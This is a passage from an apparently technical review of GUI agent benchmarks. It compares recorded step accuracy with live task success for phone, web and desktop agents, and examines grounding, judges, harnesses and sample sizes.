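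Errors in the recordings account for some of the gap. Yang and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the original AndroidControl steps had a wrong action type or location. A flawless agent would therefore have scored only about 80%, and if the errors were scattered at random, about two-thirds of five-step demonstrations would contain at least one. To clean the data, they had another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check each recorded action in a sample of 500 steps against its low-level description. The table uses the 398 steps that remained, so most of these errors no longer affect its figures. However, Qwen3-VL-32B may have kept some mistakes that other Qwen models also make, which would slightly inflate their scores.

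Valid actions that get no credit, such as opening an app by name where the demonstrator scrolled to find it, probably matter more. Some evidence comes from letting a model try each step four times and counting the step as correct if any attempt matches the demonstrator's action. This raises Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 56.5% to 72.9%, so on about one step in six the model produced the demonstrator's action, but not as its first answer. Some of those first answers will have been mistakes and others equally good routes, and comparing them with the recording doesn't show which were which.

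Counting every valid alternative action as correct wouldn't close the gap. If GPT-4o always chose a valid action and carried it out as accurately as it follows low-level instructions, 78.4% of the time, it would finish only 9% of ten-step tasks. The rest of the gap must be due to easier screens or to recovery from errors. On a running phone, a missed tap usually leaves the screen unchanged or opens something that the back button closes.

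Two models' ranking can also reverse between step accuracy and task success because models differ in how often they leave the demonstrator's route and how well they recover afterwards. Label errors are less likely to reverse the ranking because they lower every model's score.

Differences also come from memory, which the recorded test mostly leaves out. Yang and colleagues added a module that summarises each step, without changing the models. Task success on AndroidWorld rose from 7.8% to 15.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 30.4% to 39.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

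Written reasoning before each action also affects live tasks more than recorded steps. A 3B model trained and run with reasoning scored 55.8% on AndroidControl's high-level steps, and the same recipe without it scored 48.7%. On AndroidWorld, removing reasoning lowered the score from 25.2% to 12.2%. A plausible reason is that an agent on an unfamiliar screen has to work out what went wrong, and recordings made by competent people contain few such screens.

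### When a recorded score predicts live success

Developers mostly use recorded tests to choose between versions of their own model. Yang and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained 3B and 7B models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each action that matched the demonstrator's, and measured intermediate versions (checkpoints) on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld.

Half of the comparison used a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from the starting model. The penalty had little effect on the reward during training. Without it, scores on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld got noticeably worse even as the reward kept rising, and the models came to use a narrower range of actions.

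| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation (how close to a straight line) | Spearman correlation (agreement in rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trained without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Across all checkpoints, the Pearson correlation was 0.76. The pattern fits the theorem in *GUI-Libra*, in which a recorded score is informative only while the agent stays near the recorded situations. But judging from the reported p-values, each group had only about 14 checkpoints, so the difference between 0.89 and 0.63 could be due to chance. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would.

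A change of training method can break the link even when the starting model is the same. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of supervised training for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Supervised training | High-level steps correct | AndroidWorld tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with written reasoning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Adding examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Also giving more weight to actions and coordinates | 44.5% | 13.0% |

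A developer who picked the agent with the best step score would have chosen the worst of the three. Counting the best of four attempts would have helped here, since by that measure the standard method scored 59.8%, below the other two at 64.8% and 64.6%.

### The same tasks, recorded and live

AndroidControl and AndroidWorld use different apps and tasks, which may explain some of the mismatch. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares step accuracy and task success more directly. The team, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, recorded 109 tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, totaling 545 steps, and then ran 86 of them live. They tested their own UItron models and ByteDance's UI-TARS models.

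The recorded tasks average five steps, so the table also gives the fifth power of each step rate, which is what multiplication would predict.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Predicted for five steps | Recorded tasks matched throughout | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 24% | 22.4% | not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 28% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 34% | 32.8% | not reported |
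| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 39% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Within the recording, where an agent can't recover from a mistake, simple multiplication predicts task success fairly well, to within about two points for four of the agents and about five for UItron-72B. It also explains why the best and worst UI-TARS models are only 5.4 points apart on steps but 10.4 points apart on tasks.

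The live scores are all higher than the recorded ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to explore and to return from a wrong screen. Their explanation is reasonable, but three other differences between the tests could also have contributed. They left 23 tasks out of the live test because of login problems and other failures, and those tasks may have been harder than average. GPT-4o judged the live runs, and Yang and colleagues replaced that model as a judge on a web benchmark after seeing it pass runs that had failed. The UItron models also had an extra round of reinforcement learning before the live test but not before the recorded one. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the only agent in the table with the same weights in both tests, gained 9.6 points.

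### AndroidWorld near its ceiling

AndroidWorld no longer separates the best phone agents. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading frameworks on the AndroidWorld leaderboard had passed 90% by December 2025. That leaves fewer than 12 of the 116 tasks where a stronger agent could do better. In late 2026, a high score is therefore the minimum to expect of a good phone agent, and a difference of two or three points between two such agents means very little.

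Single models without a surrounding framework scored lower on AndroidWorld at that time. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.7% for the largest MAI-UI model, ahead of 73.3% for UI-TARS-2 and 69.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller MAI-UI models also had similar step accuracy but different task success. MAI-UI-2B and MAI-UI-8B scored 67.3% and 69.1% on high-level AndroidControl, but 49.1% and 70.7% on AndroidWorld. The MAI-UI models were trained partly in live emulators, where an agent can learn from the results of its own mistakes.

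Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for a single model. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 34.8% of AndroidWorld tasks in Yang and colleagues' tests, while Zhou and colleagues list 57.3%, citing the model's developers. AndroidControl scores are also hard to compare because studies judge taps differently. Some accept any tap within a fixed distance of the recorded one, which is too generous for small buttons and too strict for large ones. Yang and colleagues instead find the screen element nearest to the tap and check whether it is the right one.

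### Longer tasks across several apps

Kong and colleagues built MobileWorld as a harder successor to AndroidWorld. It has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62.2% of the tasks use more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent that combined GPT-5 with the grounder UI-Ins-7B averaged 27.8 steps on MobileWorld and 14.3 on AndroidWorld, including failed runs, with a limit of 50 steps on both.

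Of the 201 tasks, 116 need only the screen. Another 45 omit a necessary fact, such as an email address, which the agent has to request from a simulated user. The other 40 combine the screen with external tools. Several agents in the comparison had no way to ask questions or call tools, and the overall score counts those tasks as failures, so the fairer comparison is on the screen-only tasks. Zhou and colleagues report both benchmarks for the same agents:

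| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld, screen-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7% | 12.8% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 65.9% | 16.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 7.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 27.5% |
| MAI-UI-235B | 76.7% | 39.7% |

Task length alone can't explain drops of this size. If GUI-Owl-7B were equally likely to fail at each step on both benchmarks, doubling the number of steps would lower its success rate from 66% to about 45%, but it completed only 7.7% of MobileWorld tasks. Each step in MobileWorld must therefore also be harder for this agent, perhaps because it has to carry information between apps or because the apps are unfamiliar. Familiarity may also help the MAI-UI models. They come from the same Alibaba lab as MobileWorld, and their training environment included Mattermost, Mastodon and a shopping app that MobileWorld also uses.

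The highest overall score in the original study was 51.7%, for GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B. Kong and colleagues also paired this grounder with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences between these three agents come mainly from the planner. On screen-only tasks, Gemini scored 55.6% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%. On tasks with a missing fact, GPT-5 finished 62.2% and Gemini finished 24.4%. GPT-5 asked an average of 1.11 questions per task when a fact was missing, and Gemini asked 0.36.

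Kong and colleagues also read through failed runs and describe typical cases, though they don't count them. The problems they single out have causes other than missed taps. One agent, asked for the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", assumed the hometown was Shanghai. Another, asked to rename every file in a folder in order of creation, renamed several correctly, then lost track of which ones it had done and began renaming them again.

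## Web agents: recorded steps in Mind2Web and live tasks in WebArena

On phones, step accuracy ranks agents roughly correctly, with some clear exceptions. Exceptions are more frequent on the web, probably because websites usually offer more routes to the same page. Researchers have compared Mind2Web scores with results on live websites since early 2024.

### The same tasks, recorded and live

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent called SeeAct and tested it on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first on the recorded pages and then on the real websites. SeeAct used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to look at a screenshot and describe the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A ranking model narrowed the page's several hundred elements to 50 candidates, and GPT-4V picked the one that fit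 its description. Grounding in this study therefore means choosing an element from a list instead of giving coordinates.

Zheng and colleagues compared SeeAct with GPT-4, which read only the page's code, and with FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model fine-tuned on Mind2Web's demonstrations. They also tried a version with perfect grounding, in which GPT-4V described each action and a person carried it out.

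| System | Recorded steps correct | Recorded tasks correct throughout | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 44.5% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, reading only code | 29.7% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list | 37.9% | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person doing the grounding | 63.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |

The step scores are averages over three groups of test tasks. FLAN-T5-XL's score is based on the full test sets, and the other scores are based on samples of 30 tasks per group.

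GPT-4 got far fewer recorded steps right than FLAN-T5-XL but finished 12 live tasks to FLAN-T5-XL's 8. That 4.4-point lead is only four tasks, so it could be chance. The comparison with GPT-4V is more convincing. When choosing from a list, GPT-4V scored lower than FLAN-T5-XL on both recorded measures, yet it finished 34 live tasks to FLAN-T5-XL's 8.

Zheng and colleagues say the live scores are higher largely because tasks can be completed in more than one way. In one task, the demonstrator clicked "More" and then "Natural products database". GPT-4V instead chose a link called "Natural products information", which led directly to the right page, but this was scored as an error because it didn't match the recorded step.

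They also calculated a more lenient recorded score that allowed one mismatch per task. By this measure, FLAN-T5-XL completed 24.4% of tasks and GPT-4V 12.2%. FLAN-T5-XL's live result was far below its lenient score, and GPT-4V's was far above. This suggests that many of GPT-4V's mismatches were valid alternatives or mistakes it could recover from, while a single mismatch by FLAN-T5-XL was often an error it couldn't recover from.

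Some of the difference comes from how Zheng and colleagues ran the live test. They updated old dates, replaced tasks that no longer worked and closed pop-up advertisements by hand. They also gave the GPT-4V agent two actions that FLAN-T5-XL lacked, pressing Enter and ending the task.

### What perfect grounding was worth

GPT-4V finished 34 of the 90 live tasks when it did the grounding by choosing from a list, and 46 when a person did the grounding. Perfect grounding therefore removed about a fifth of its 56 failures and left the other 44.

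Grounding made a much larger difference to single steps. Without a person's help with grounding, GPT-4V's step accuracy fell from 63.0% to 37.9%, a loss of about 40% of the steps it would otherwise have got right. If every such loss had ruined the task, GPT-4V would have kept only about 3% of its successes on seven-step tasks, about the average length in Mind2Web. On the live websites it kept 74% of its successes, presumably because it could often go back and try again. The benefit of perfect grounding grew with task length, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to grounding errors carrying over into later steps.

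The 44 remaining failures must have had other causes, such as choosing the wrong action, losing track of a requirement or stopping at the wrong time. In the recorded test, even with perfect grounding, GPT-4V chose a different element from the demonstrator on about 30% of steps, though some of those choices were valid. The 51.1% figure may be slightly too high, because a person can understand a vague description that a program would misread.

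In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined the failures of Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. They attributed 57.7% of these failures to filtering and sorting and 19.6% to navigation. Operator often overlooked numerical or date limits in the instructions, or applied the wrong range. A missed click can also cause a filtering error, but better grounding doesn't help an agent that never tries to set a required price limit.

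### How the tasks and the judge change the score

Recordings of websites go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated recorded routes. They built a live successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 public websites. They classed tasks as easy if a person needed at most five steps, medium if they needed six to ten, and hard if they needed eleven or more.

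At the time, the developers of Operator and of Browser Use, another web agent, were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of live tasks on 15 websites. To see how hard those tasks were, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer on that page, without using the rest of the website. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

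They then ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web, starting each on the relevant website and telling it not to use Google, and had people judge the results. Operator finished 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 finished 56.3%. The other four finished between 28% and 31%. Browser Use, at 30.0%, did no better than the year-old SeeAct, at 30.7%.

Success rates fell sharply on longer tasks. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard lists Claude Computer Use 3.7 at 90.4% on easy tasks, 49.0% on medium ones and 32.4% on hard ones. As on MobileWorld, length alone can't explain the drop. If each step carried the same risk, the agent would still complete 74% of tasks three times as long as the easy ones. Long tasks may also involve more conditions to track.

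The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, an automatic judge in which a language model lists a task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. For the same Operator runs, human judges gave a success rate of 61.3%, while WebJudge gave 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini, a difference of 13.5 points between the two models.

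Reported scores have risen greatly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for the model using only screenshots, and a Browser Use system led Steel.dev's June 2026 list with 97.0%. But the two companies used different judges, and Browser Use built its own. On the same list, Yutori's Navigator agent scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. Agents have clearly improved, but a difference of several points between two systems means little unless the same judge scored both.

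The harness also affects the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 42.3% for GPT-5 in SeeAct's harness. Yang and colleagues paired GPT-5 with the grounder UGround and measured 26.0% with one judge and 33.3% with another.

### Which rankings hold up on live websites

Yang and colleagues ran many of the same systems on recorded and live web tasks. For the recorded test, they used a corrected version of Mind2Web, in which they rewrote each task's action history from symbolic code into ordinary language. The live tests were Online-Mind2Web, with a limit of 30 steps, and WebArena-Lite-v2, a smaller benchmark related to WebArena, with a limit of 15.

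| System | Recorded steps correct | Online-Mind2Web, o4-mini as judge | Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge-7B as judge | WebArena-Lite-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 9.7% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 18.7% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% | not reported |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7% | 13.7% | 29.0% | 16.7% |
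| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8% | 11.0% | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 7.3% | 19.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 26.0% | 33.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.0% | not reported | not reported | 15.6% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 19.3% | 36.7% | 26.6% |

Closely related models rank similarly on recorded steps and live tasks. Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen models and the four GUI-Libra models they trained from them. On WebArena-Lite-v2, these eight ranked in the same order as on recorded steps, except that GUI-Libra-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B, only 1.1 points apart on recorded steps, swapped places. On Online-Mind2Web, every GUI-Libra model beat the model it was trained from, whichever judge scored the tasks.

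The rankings are much less reliable across model families. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is almost nine points ahead of GPT-4o on recorded steps, but it scores more than ten points lower on live tasks under both judges. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is 12 points ahead of GPT-4o on recorded steps but also finishes fewer live tasks, though the WebArena-Lite-v2 scores for both models come from a separate study.

Thirteen systems have scores on both Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web. If the two judges' scores are averaged, the correlation between recorded and live results is 0.73, but it drops to 0.43 without the weakest system, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Step accuracy on Mind2Web can thus identify a very poor web agent, but it only weakly predicts which of two competent ones is better.

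GUI-Libra-8B scores ten points higher than GPT-4.1 on recorded steps but does about equally well on live websites. One reason may be that GUI-Libra's training data includes Mind2Web recordings, as FLAN-T5-XL's did. Part of its lead on recorded steps may come from learning which of several good routes Mind2Web's demonstrators preferred, which doesn't help on a live site.

The ranking of the best systems on Online-Mind2Web is also uncertain. GPT-5 ranks first with o4-mini as the judge, but GPT-4.1 and GUI-Libra-8B rank above it with WebJudge-7B. With 300 tasks, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

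Click tests can mislead developers even about versions of the same model. Extra grounding examples raised GUI-Libra-4B's ScreenSpot-Pro score but lowered its step accuracy on Mind2Web from 49.1% to 43.9%.

### WebArena in late 2026

The original WebArena is still in use, but its best scores have hardly changed this year. In late November 2026, Steel.dev listed WebTactix, a system built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, in first place with a result from February. Its developers excluded 13 of the 812 tasks, and it completed 594 of the remaining 799, or 74.3%. Operator scored 58.1% in January 2025. Qwen-UI-Agent's 73.6% is close to the top, although *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that its developers had corrected some of the reference answers and checks.

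These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores from 36.2% to 52.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The listed systems that score above 70% add their own search, memory and grounding.

The top WebArena scores are also close to the maximum achievable. *WebChoreArena* (2025) estimates that faulty tasks and checks limit even a perfect agent to about 80%. *WebArena Verified* is a repaired edition whose developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and made the scoring stricter. OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on this edition. This score can't show whether GPT-5.4 is a worse web agent than WebTactix, which scored 74.3%, because the two systems had to satisfy different checks.

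GPT-5.4 scores 25 points lower on WebArena Verified than on Online-Mind2Web, even though it could read both the page's code and screenshots on WebArena Verified. Its ability to click can't explain that difference. The benchmarks use different websites and tasks, and WebArena Verified scores results with fixed rules instead of a language model's judgment.

WebArena Verified scores can also be based on different numbers of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for 789 tasks and omits the other 23 because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded.

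A newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), is harder for current agents. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code both finished 62.3% of tasks, and Kimi 3.1 Pro in the OpenCode harness finished 60.3%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Codex finished 81.8% of communication tasks, while the best result on business operations was Claude Code's 57.1%.

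### Similar success, different ways of working

A whole-task score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people review each run by hand and mark the first error that mattered. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues record much of this automatically. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. Software behind each site logs what the agent's clicks and typing accomplish, such as applying a filter or opening a product page.

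A typical task is to put a bag that meets certain conditions into the shopping cart, and exactly one item meets them all. Many tasks include decoys, which look the same as the target in a list of results and differ only in a detail, such as the seller, that appears on their own pages.

This lets Chung and colleagues separate finding the right item from completing the task. They count the item as found if it was the last one the agent opened before first attempting the final action.

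| Agent | Tasks finished | Right item found | Finished once found | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent, using GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

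The three smallest agents finish almost the same share of tasks, but UI-TARS takes nearly twice as many actions as Fara. UI-TARS also encounters more of the relevant information. It finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl, but more often fails to complete the task after finding it.

For all three, finding the item is the bigger obstacle. UI-TARS would finish about 49% of tasks if it never failed after finding the item, and about 74% if it always found the item and then completed tasks at its current rate.

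Missed clicks would appear in WebStep's logs as actions that accomplish nothing. GUI-Owl takes 2.7 actions for every meaningful change on the site, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes 1.5. Scrolling and typing also raise this ratio, so it is only a rough measure of how cleanly an agent operates the page.

To find where runs went wrong, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the last point they shared. Among the wrong turns that followed, the most common for every agent was opening the wrong item's page. Many of these were presumably accurate clicks on an item the agent shouldn't have chosen, so a grounding test would have counted them as correct. Other wrong turns varied by agent. GUI-Owl went wrong while filtering in 31% of cases, whereas Fara and UI-TARS went back to searching in about 30%.

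Other runs failed because the agent acted too soon, usually before it had opened enough pages to check the details. The smaller agents hadn't searched at all when they needed to in 10–16% of these cases, compared with 1–3% for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

The gap between strong and weak agents widened when Chung and colleagues raised the number of decoys from one to three. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents kept about 90% of their success at finding the right item, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. WebStep's pages load predictably and their content does not change, so these losses come from the search itself, not from the interruptions agents meet on public websites.

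## Desktop agents: what better clicking gains on OSWorld

On the web, SeeAct could choose from a list of elements taken from the page's code. Many desktop agents see only a screenshot and have to give coordinates for each click, so poor grounding can stop them from getting anything done.

### When clicking was the main obstacle

The original OSWorld study, from 2024, examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, making these the most common error. In many of these runs, the agent described the right step in its comments but missed the target when it clicked. Some agents then kept clicking near the target until they ran out of steps.

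A run with a missed click may also contain other errors that would make it fail, so accurate clicking alone wouldn't have made all of these runs succeed. But click tests confirm that the models clicked inaccurately. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a study from Microsoft and two universities, lists GPT-4o at 18.3% on the original ScreenSpot and 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Missed clicks can also lead to bad plans. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025, preprint) describes a run in which UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to find a flight from Dublin to Vienna, but the departure field was set to London Stansted. After several failed attempts to change it, the agent gave up and scrolled through the page looking for the flight. Viewed alone, the scrolling would look like a planning error.

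OSWorld-G, the click test based on OSWorld, measures grounding without planning. Xie, Deng and colleagues built it for *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) by taking screenshots from earlier models' OSWorld runs and writing instructions that already state the next action. People who knew the programs well marked the targets and checked them in the real software, which took about half an hour per item.

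Some of these instructions still require knowledge of the software. For OSWorld-G-Refined, the reworded version, Xie and colleagues changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to a request for the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. OpenAI's Operator scored 40.6% with the original wording and 57.8% with the new one. On about one item in six, it could apparently find the target once the instruction described it.

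On the 54 items that have no correct target, most of the specialised grounders never declined to click. In a working agent, such a grounder would click on something else when the planner requested a nonexistent button.

Models that clicked badly finished many more tasks when paired with a specialised grounder. GPT-4o finished 5.0% of OSWorld tasks by itself. Xie and colleagues kept it as the planner and used their own grounder, Jedi-7B, for the clicking. The pair finished 22.7% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 27.0% with a limit of 100. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, which finished 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks by itself and 51.0% with Jedi-7B. These gains may come partly from other changes to the harness, but they are strong evidence that poor clicking was limiting both models.

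### Replacing a good grounder with a better one

Once an agent has a competent grounder, a better one adds much less. Yang, Li and colleagues trained two grounders, GTA1-7B and GTA1-32B, by rewarding clicks that landed inside the target. The table compares them with Jedi-7B. All the live tests had a limit of 100 steps.

| Grounder | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G-Refined | OSWorld-Verified, o3 as planner | OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5 as planner |
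|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | not reported | 23.0% | not reported |
| Jedi-7B | 91.7% | 39.5% | 63.8% | 51.0% | not reported |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 95.2% | 63.6% | 72.2% | 55.4% | 63.4% |

With o3 as the planner, adding Jedi-7B raised task success by 28 points. Replacing Jedi-7B with GTA1-32B raised it by only another 4.4 points, although accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 24 points.

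Even those 4.4 points don't all come from clicking. At each step, the GTA1 agent samples eight possible actions from the planner, and a judge model selects one. On the original OSWorld, this selection step raised the success rate from 43.4% to 45.2% with the same grounder. If it helped as much on OSWorld-Verified, it would account for 1.8 points of the 2.1-point gap between Jedi-7B and GTA1-7B, leaving 0.3 points for the better grounder.

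Comparing GTA1-7B with GTA1-32B isolates the effect of grounding better because both agents choose actions the same way. The larger grounder adds 2.3 points with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5. Each gain is eight or nine tasks and could be due to chance, but the two are nearly equal. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 adds about 8 points with either grounder.

Xie and colleagues similarly compared two sizes of their own grounder, running each four times with GPT-4o as the planner. Jedi-7B beat Jedi-3B by about three points on each of ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. On OSWorld with 15 steps, they completed 22.7% and 22.4% of tasks respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

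A stronger planner doesn't necessarily make the grounder matter more on OSWorld. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) tested three grounders in an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the planner. The agent finished 60.1% of OSWorld tasks with Holo1.5-72B, 58.4% with Holo1.5-7B and 56.9% with UI-TARS-7B. UI-TARS-7B scores 91.6% on ScreenSpot-V2, 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 47.5% on OSWorld-G. The paper gives no click scores for the Holo models, so its results don't show how much more accurate Holo1.5-72B's clicks were than UI-TARS-7B's for the 3.2-point gain.

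The paper concludes that its test confirms the importance of accurate grounding, but the OSWorld result is weak evidence for this. Holo1.5-72B leads UI-TARS-7B by only about 12 of the 369 tasks. If the two runs had used separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 points, which is larger than the difference.

Because both runs used the same tasks, a paired test would be more sensitive. It counts only the tasks on which one agent succeeded and the other failed. A 12-task lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the agents differed on at most 37 tasks, such as 24 that only the first finished and 12 that only the second finished. It wouldn't be significant if they differed on 60.

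Many task outcomes would change between runs even with the same grounder. Surfer 2's success rate rises from 60.1% to 72.0% if it gets five attempts at each task. Each of the four extra attempts adds less than the one before, so the second attempt must add at least a quarter of that rise, or about 11 tasks. About as many tasks should succeed on the first attempt and fail on the second, so two runs of the same agent would differ on at least 22 tasks.

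Andreux and colleagues also found that small changes in prompt wording moved accuracy by 5–10%, more than the gap between the best and worst of their three grounders. But UI-TARS-7B also did worse than a Holo model on phones and websites, so better clicking probably helps at least a little.

The live test in *GUI-Actor* is much too small to rank grounders. It used 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld, with GPT-4o as the planner:

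| Grounder | Tasks finished | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | 6 | 12.2% |
| OmniAgent | 5 | 10.2% |
| NAVI | 5 | 10.2% |
| Aguvis-7B | 2 | 4.0% |

GUI-Actor-7B completed only one more task than either OmniAgent or NAVI. Its success rate has a standard error of 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%.

A paired test wouldn't make the result significant either. With so few successes, GUI-Actor-7B would have to finish at least six tasks that the other model failed, and fail none that the other model finished. Even its lead over Aguvis-7B is not significant. At best, GUI-Actor-7B finished both of Aguvis-7B's tasks and four more, and a four-to-nil split in either direction has a 12.5% probability if the two models are equally good.

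Researchers would need about 3,700 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference at these success rates, if each agent were tested on a separate sample of tasks. If both agents attempted the same tasks and their outcomes differed on 6% of them, a paired test would need about 1,100 tasks.

Click tests can detect differences that such a small live test can't. On the 1,581 items of ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor-7B scored 40.7%, while the version of Aguvis-7B used in the live test scored 15.6%. The difference is nearly 400 items, far too large to be chance. A click test is the better way to find out which grounder clicks more accurately, but it won't show how many more tasks the agent will finish.

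### Why the gains shrink

An accurate click helps only if the planner has chosen the right action. If the planner chooses correctly on half the steps, raising click accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the share of correct steps only from 47.5% to 49.5%.

The same limit applies to whole tasks. Suppose a task needs ten clicks, the agent repairs 80% of its misses, and any planning error makes the task fail. The chance of success is the chance of an error-free plan multiplied by the chance that the agent repairs every miss. With 95% click accuracy, each click has a 1% chance of being a miss that the agent doesn't repair, so the chance of avoiding such a miss in all ten clicks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The table gives the results for a weak planner and a strong one. The numbers are illustrative, not fitted to any agent.

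| Click accuracy | Tasks finished if 25% of plans are sound | Tasks finished if 90% of plans are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 80% | 17% | 60% |
| 95% | 23% | 81% |
| 99% | 25% | 88% |

With the weak planner, raising click accuracy from 20% to 95% adds 18 points, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds only 2. GPT-4o similarly gained a lot from its first good grounder and almost nothing from a slightly better one. With the strong planner, going from 95% to 99% adds 7 points and removes more than a third of the remaining failures.

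The other Surfer 2 tests fit this pattern:

| Benchmark | Success with UI-TARS-7B | Success with a Holo1.5 model | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 56.9% | 60.1% | 7% |
| AndroidWorld | 81.9% | 87.1% | 29% |
| WebVoyager | 94.7% | 97.1% | 45% |

Across these benchmarks, a better grounder removes a larger share of an agent's remaining failures when the agent already finishes more tasks. This pattern is suggestive at most, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways and the gain on AndroidWorld is only about six tasks. Still, it is a reason to expect that grounding could matter more again on the desktop as planners improve, at least for tasks that depend on small or unlabelled targets.

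Planners can also avoid difficult clicks. GTA1's planner is instructed to use keyboard shortcuts instead of clicking or dragging wherever possible. It can also open a program by name, select text by giving the first and last phrases, and write values directly into spreadsheet cells. None of these actions requires the grounder. When the planner does need a click, the instructions for o3 require a detailed description of the element's appearance and function. Such descriptions resemble the reworded instructions in OSWorld-G, on which grounders score higher.

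By late 2025, the best general models no longer needed a separate grounder to do well on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 62.9% of tasks on the official OSWorld-Verified board with a limit of 100 steps. Surfer 2 finished slightly fewer using the same model as its planner, along with its best grounder. The harnesses differed, so the grounder may still have helped, but it clearly gave Sonnet far less than the 28 points that o3 had gained.

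### Accurate clicks without a strong planner

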